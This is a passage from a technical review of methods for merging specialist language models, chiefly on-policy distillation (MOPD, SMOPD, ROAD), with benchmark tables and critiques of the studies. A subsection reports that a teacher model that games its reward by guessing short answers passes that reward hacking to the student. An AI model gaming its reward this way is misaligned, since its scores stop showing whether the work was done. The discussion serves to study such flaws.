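| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
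|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on text written by the teachers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the teachers' parameters | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding the teachers' parameter changes (task arithmetic) | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

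Averaging the three models did poorly because it adds only one third of each model's change to the starting model. The merged model achieved about one third of the improvement. Task arithmetic, which lets developers scale the changes separately, came close to joint training.

Sequential training did worst on mathematics, the second of the three domains, where accuracy fell while the model trained on software. In SACPO's theory, a KL penalty towards the previous stage's policy preserves the earlier aim. Ma and colleagues list no such penalty in their training settings, so this result is not evidence against SACPO.

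MOPD's lead over joint training is less secure than it appears from the averages. On SWE-bench Verified, the software test, MOPD solved 50.4% of tasks and joint training 48.8%. The benchmark has 500 tasks and each model attempted them once, so the difference is eight tasks, which account for more than half of MOPD's overall lead. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, joint training scored 52.7% and MOPD 51.5%. Ma and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

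The training settings also differed. Joint training used eight responses to each of 256 prompts per batch, while MOPD used one response to each of 2,048. Part of this difference is unavoidable because GRPO needs several responses per prompt to calculate an advantage, but MOPD still used a wider range of prompts in each update.

A more basic limit is that each prompt in joint training came from one domain and received only that domain's reward, as the general prompts did in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1. The rewards were not added together, so the experiment compares two ways of learning several skills. It doesn't show whether distillation handles helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompt better than a weighted sum does.

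### Why the teachers' origin matters

Ma and colleagues also replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model that they had not trained from the student's starting point. The student's average mathematics score fell from 50.0% before distillation to 48.6% after it. In a variant that compares the student with the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and mathematics accuracy fell below 1%. Both variants had worked well with teachers trained from the student's starting point.

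The outside teacher's divergence from the student started at about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the related teacher. When the student generates text that the teacher would hardly ever generate, nearly every token receives a negative reward, and the student learns little about what to generate instead.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, Δ-MOPD, which measures how each teacher's outputs changed during its own training and adds that change to the student's starting outputs. This separates what a teacher learned from the traits it already had. Yang and colleagues did the same by measuring the log-ratio against the teacher's starting model.

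A teacher's training method also affects how well its skills transfer. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared teachers trained by reinforcement learning with teachers of similar ability trained on example answers. Students of the reinforcement-learning teachers averaged 60.0% over three domains, and students of the other teachers averaged 59.0%. Reinforcement learning had moved the teachers' parameters less far from the shared starting point, which is a plausible cause of this small gap.

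### What developers of large models did

Xiaomi used MOPD to train MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, with teachers for mathematics, code, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. The merged model matched or beat the relevant teacher on five of seven benchmarks. It scored below the teacher on IFBench, a test of instruction following (66.7 against 68.9), and on SWE-bench Verified (73.4 against 74.2), but did much better on both than before distillation. At this scale, Ma and colleagues compared the merged model with the teachers and the starting model, but not with joint training.

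DeepSeek has used both approaches. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek merged specialists in 2025 by fine-tuning a student on their responses. Performance dropped slightly, but a further round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks recovered the loss. DeepSeek later adopted MOPD for V4.

Wang, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the specialists' responses is also a good first step before on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which works only if that text is already reasonably good. They merged specialists in airline support, telecom support and two text games into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the telecom tasks, the specialist had a 67.8% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. The merged model reached 58.3% with on-policy distillation alone, 64.9%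 with fine-tuning alone, and 69.4% with fine-tuning followed by distillation.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters and seven teachers. Six teachers learned by reinforcement learning. The seventh, for software engineering, learned from example answers, and teachers of that kind transferred less well in *Train4Merge*. The company wanted the merged model to reason, write code, use tools and abstain when it can't answer a question. Abstaining can conflict with answering more questions correctly, so the merge combines aims that may compete as well as separate skills.

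Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recipe closest to a merge of conflicting aims. Reflection AI trained one expert for agentic tasks and another for alignment, then merged them by on-policy distillation into Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates describe the finished model, so they do not separate the effect of the merge from that of the alignment expert's training.

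### Two teachers on the same prompt

*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation where several aims apply to every response. It built on GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them together. The researchers found that under GDPO, a reward the model rarely earns can still have little effect on training. For example, if only 1% of responses have the right format, 92% of groups of eight contain no correctly formatted response, so the format reward has no effect in those groups.

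SMOPD has two stages:

1. Developers train one teacher per reward with GDPO, giving that reward most of the weight. For tool calling, the accuracy teacher used weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the format teacher reversed them. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the weights were 0.7 and 0.3.
2. The student writes responses, and both teachers give their probabilities for the next token at every position. The student learns to match the plain average of the two distributions. At the same time, it trains on both rewards with ordinary equal-weight GDPO, which Wang, Bao and colleagues call the anchor.

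SMOPD minimises KL(π_mix || π), the reverse of the usual direction, where π is the student and π_mix is the average of the teachers. This penalises the student for assigning low probability to anything that either teacher often generates. It suits tool calling, where one teacher has learned the format and the other has learned which function to call.

The plain average is a less obvious choice for safety because it keeps answers that only one teacher supports, such as the sedative answer in the dog example. SMOPD relies on the anchor to correct such cases.

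The table gives the main results. For tool calling, the score is the accuracy reward plus the format reward, with a maximum of 4. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it is the average score from two reward models over three sets of prompts.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | SMOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen 1.5B | 1.787 | 1.849 | 1.864 | 2.740 |
| Tool calling, Qwen 3B | 2.758 | 2.728 | 2.707 | 2.738 |
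| Helpful and harmless, Qwen 3B | 5.607 | 5.598 | 5.650 | 5.669 |
| Helpful and harmless, Qwen 7B | 5.425 | 5.498 | 5.571 | 5.646 |
| Helpful and harmless, Llama 3B | 5.461 | 5.583 | 5.605 | 5.590 |

GD²PO is a version of GDPO that discards responses whose normalised scores have opposite signs.

The large gain on the smallest model comes almost entirely from correct formatting, which rose from 8.8% with GDPO to 97.5% with SMOPD. But the format teacher scored 2.746, slightly more than SMOPD. That teacher is just a GDPO model with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so choosing better weights would have achieved the same score without distillation. Liu and colleagues' own GDPO runs on a similar task reached 80.7% correct formatting with a Qwen model of the same size, which suggests that the GDPO baseline here was unusually weak. SMOPD did better on API-Bank, a separate test of tool use, scoring 87.1% compared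 with 83.6% for GDPO and 80.2% for the format teacher.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored highest. The test set had only 80 prompts, so the differences there mean little.

The strongest evidence for SMOPD comes from the 7-billion-parameter model. SMOPD scored 5.12 on helpfulness and 6.18 on harmlessness, compared with 4.99 and 6.01 for GDPO. It was about as harmless as the harmlessness teacher and clearly more helpful. However, the scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they do not measure whether people would prefer the answers. SMOPD also needs three training runs where GDPO needs one, and some of the gain could come from the extra training.

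Wang, Bao and colleagues removed the anchor to see what distillation achieves alone. The student scored 5.544 without the anchor and 5.639 with it, while its two teachers scored 5.500 and 5.522. Once the student matches the average of its teachers, distillation cannot improve it further, but the rewards still can. Most of SMOPD's lead over GDPO on this model therefore depended on using distillation and the rewards together.

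Another version, trained with KL(π || π_mix), scored 5.563. Both directions of the KL divergence have the same optimum, π_mix. We can't tell from this comparison which direction is better, because one version learned from the 16 most likely tokens at each position and the other learned only from the token the student had written. Neither version used the geometric mixture, which is the target that corresponds to a weighted sum of rewards.

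### When teachers pull the student in different directions

Routing prevents teachers from disagreeing about a prompt, but Tian and colleagues still found interference between the medical teacher and the other two. The table gives the average accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.37 | 52.97 | 41.01 |
| A separate student for each teacher | 44.27 | 60.91 | 47.90 |
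| Mathematics and code teachers | 46.12 | 61.24 | |
| Mathematics and medical teachers | 45.97 | | 39.45 |
| Code and medical teachers | | 60.53 | 40.75 |
| All three teachers | 46.98 | 61.26 | 41.03 |
| All three teachers, with ROAD | 47.29 | 62.94 | 48.45 |

Adding either mathematics or code eliminated the gains the student would have made from the medical teacher and left it slightly worse at medicine than before training. Its accuracy in mathematics and code barely fell.

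Tian and colleagues traced the problem to conflicts between the domains' gradients. With medicine in the mixture, the gradients conflicted in many layers, and the share of conflicting layers grew later in training. They also had two teachers score the same responses. In the 20% of medical batches where the teachers agreed most, their gradients conflicted 46% of the time, compared with 76% in the 20% where they disagreed most.

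Their remedy, ROAD MOPD, uses the other teachers to check every token. It strengthens the update if both teachers favour a token more than the starting model does, or both favour it less, and weakens the update if they disagree. ROAD then removes part of any update that would move the student away from the other teacher, while keeping the update above a minimum length. This recovered the medical gains without losing the others.

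The medical teacher may be a special case because it came from an 8-billion-parameter model that other developers had trained, while the mathematics and code teachers were specialised versions of the student's own model. Ma and colleagues' experiment with an outside teacher suggests that such teachers are harder to learn from. But the medical teacher worked well when used alone, so its origin cannot be the whole explanation. A test with a medical teacher trained from the student's own starting point would separate the effect of origin from other causes.

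Other remedies also help. CaMOPD, an earlier method that separates updates for recovering a skill from those for preserving one, reached about 47.8% on medicine alongside mathematics. Conflict between teachers therefore doesn't rule out distillation, but it is a reason to test each combination before relying on it.

### Whether a teacher's flaws pass to the student

A student that exactly matches its teacher also copies the teacher's faults. If the mathematics teacher has learned to guess short answers, as the models in *Multi-Reward Hacking* did, distillation rewards the student for guessing.

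The direction of the divergence affects how strong this pressure is. If a teacher uses a hack in 5% of its responses, a student that never uses it can have a divergence KL(π || π_teacher) of only 0.05, so the pressure to learn the hack is weak. If the teacher uses the hack 95% of the time, the divergence is 3.0 and the pressure is strong. With SMOPD's direction, a student that never used even the rare hack would have an infinite divergence, although the anchor could counter this pressure if the rewards detect the hack.

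*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen teachers on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the starting model. On harder competition problems, the teachers scored 11.4 points below the starting model and the students scored 8.6 points below it, so the students showed most of their teachers' loss.

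The size of these losses partly reflects how the researchers grouped the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as outside the training range if at least one teacher scored 97% or less of the starting model's score, which selects benchmarks where teachers did badly. This selection matters less when comparing methods on the same benchmarks. When several teachers or datasets were combined, MOPD lost 11.2 points and reinforcement learning on the mixed data lost 15.7.

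Some of the loss came from the training problems, which were too narrow for the student to learn what the teacher could do elsewhere. The student ended 3.0 points below its starting score even when the researchers distilled Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student on the harder problems. Combining a capable teacher with broader problems removed the loss.

Students also had difficulty combining skills learned from separate teachers. One student trained on code and long documents improved on tests of each skill. But on programming tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as the starting model and worse than both teachers. This raises the question of whether a student that is safe in conversation and competent as an agent will also be safe as an agent.

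Separate teachers make flaws easier to find, because developers can test each teacher before the merge and retrain only the faulty one. With joint training, a faulty reward for one domain can force developers to repeat the whole run.

### Compute and changing the balance later

Ma and colleagues describe MOPD as much more efficient than joint training. MOPD reached the teachers' level with about 25,000 samples for instruction following and 30,000 for software, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. These figures exclude the teachers' own training, which took about 175,000 sequences each for mathematics and instruction following and 150,000 for software. With that training included, MOPD used about as much reinforcement learning as joint training, plus the distillation.

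MOPD saves time and repeated work. Separate teams can train the teachers in parallel, each with its own settings. Ma and colleagues ran the teachers on separate machines while the student was still generating other responses, so scoring the student's text added almost nothing to the running time, though the extra machines add to the cost.

The methods differ most in what happens when a developer wants a different balance.

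| Method | Training needed at first | To change the balance | Models running in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rewards | One run | Train again | One |
| Averaged parameters | One run per aim | Average again | One |
| MOD | One run per aim | Change the weights, even for a single request | One per aim |
| MOPD or SMOPD | One run per teacher, then distillation | Repeat the distillation, and sometimes retrain a teacher | One |

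In the tax example, a policy trained with fixed weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, with β = 0.1, explains how to hide income 79% of the time. If a user cares four times as much about harmlessness as about helpfulness, the policy's average score under that user's weights is 0.29. A mixture of the two separately trained policies, using the user's weights, would score 0.79. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes this problem for policies trained with a weak KL penalty.

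However, the mixture depends on very small probabilities. The helpfulness policy suggests moving abroad only 0.005% of the time, and the calculation is accurate only if that number is. A weaker penalty during training makes such probabilities even smaller, so a developer who plans to adjust the balance later has a reason to keep the penalty fairly strong.

A model with averaged parameters takes less compute to run than MOD, but its quality is less predictable. In Wachi and colleagues' tests, quality depended on which two models they averaged.

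Distillation can also use an adjustable target. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its target by multiplying the student's starting policy by a ratio for each skill, π⁺/π⁻, where π⁺ is a model with the skill and π⁻ is one without it. Each ratio has an exponent that sets its weight, and the order of the skills does not affect the target. A developer can change the exponents without retraining the source models, but must then repeat the distillation.

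In ordinary MOPD, changing the share of prompts from each domain does not have the same effect. Sending more prompts to a safety teacher makes the student match that teacher more closely on those prompts, but it does not change how cautious the teacher is. A developer who finds the teacher too quick to refuse has to retrain it or choose another.
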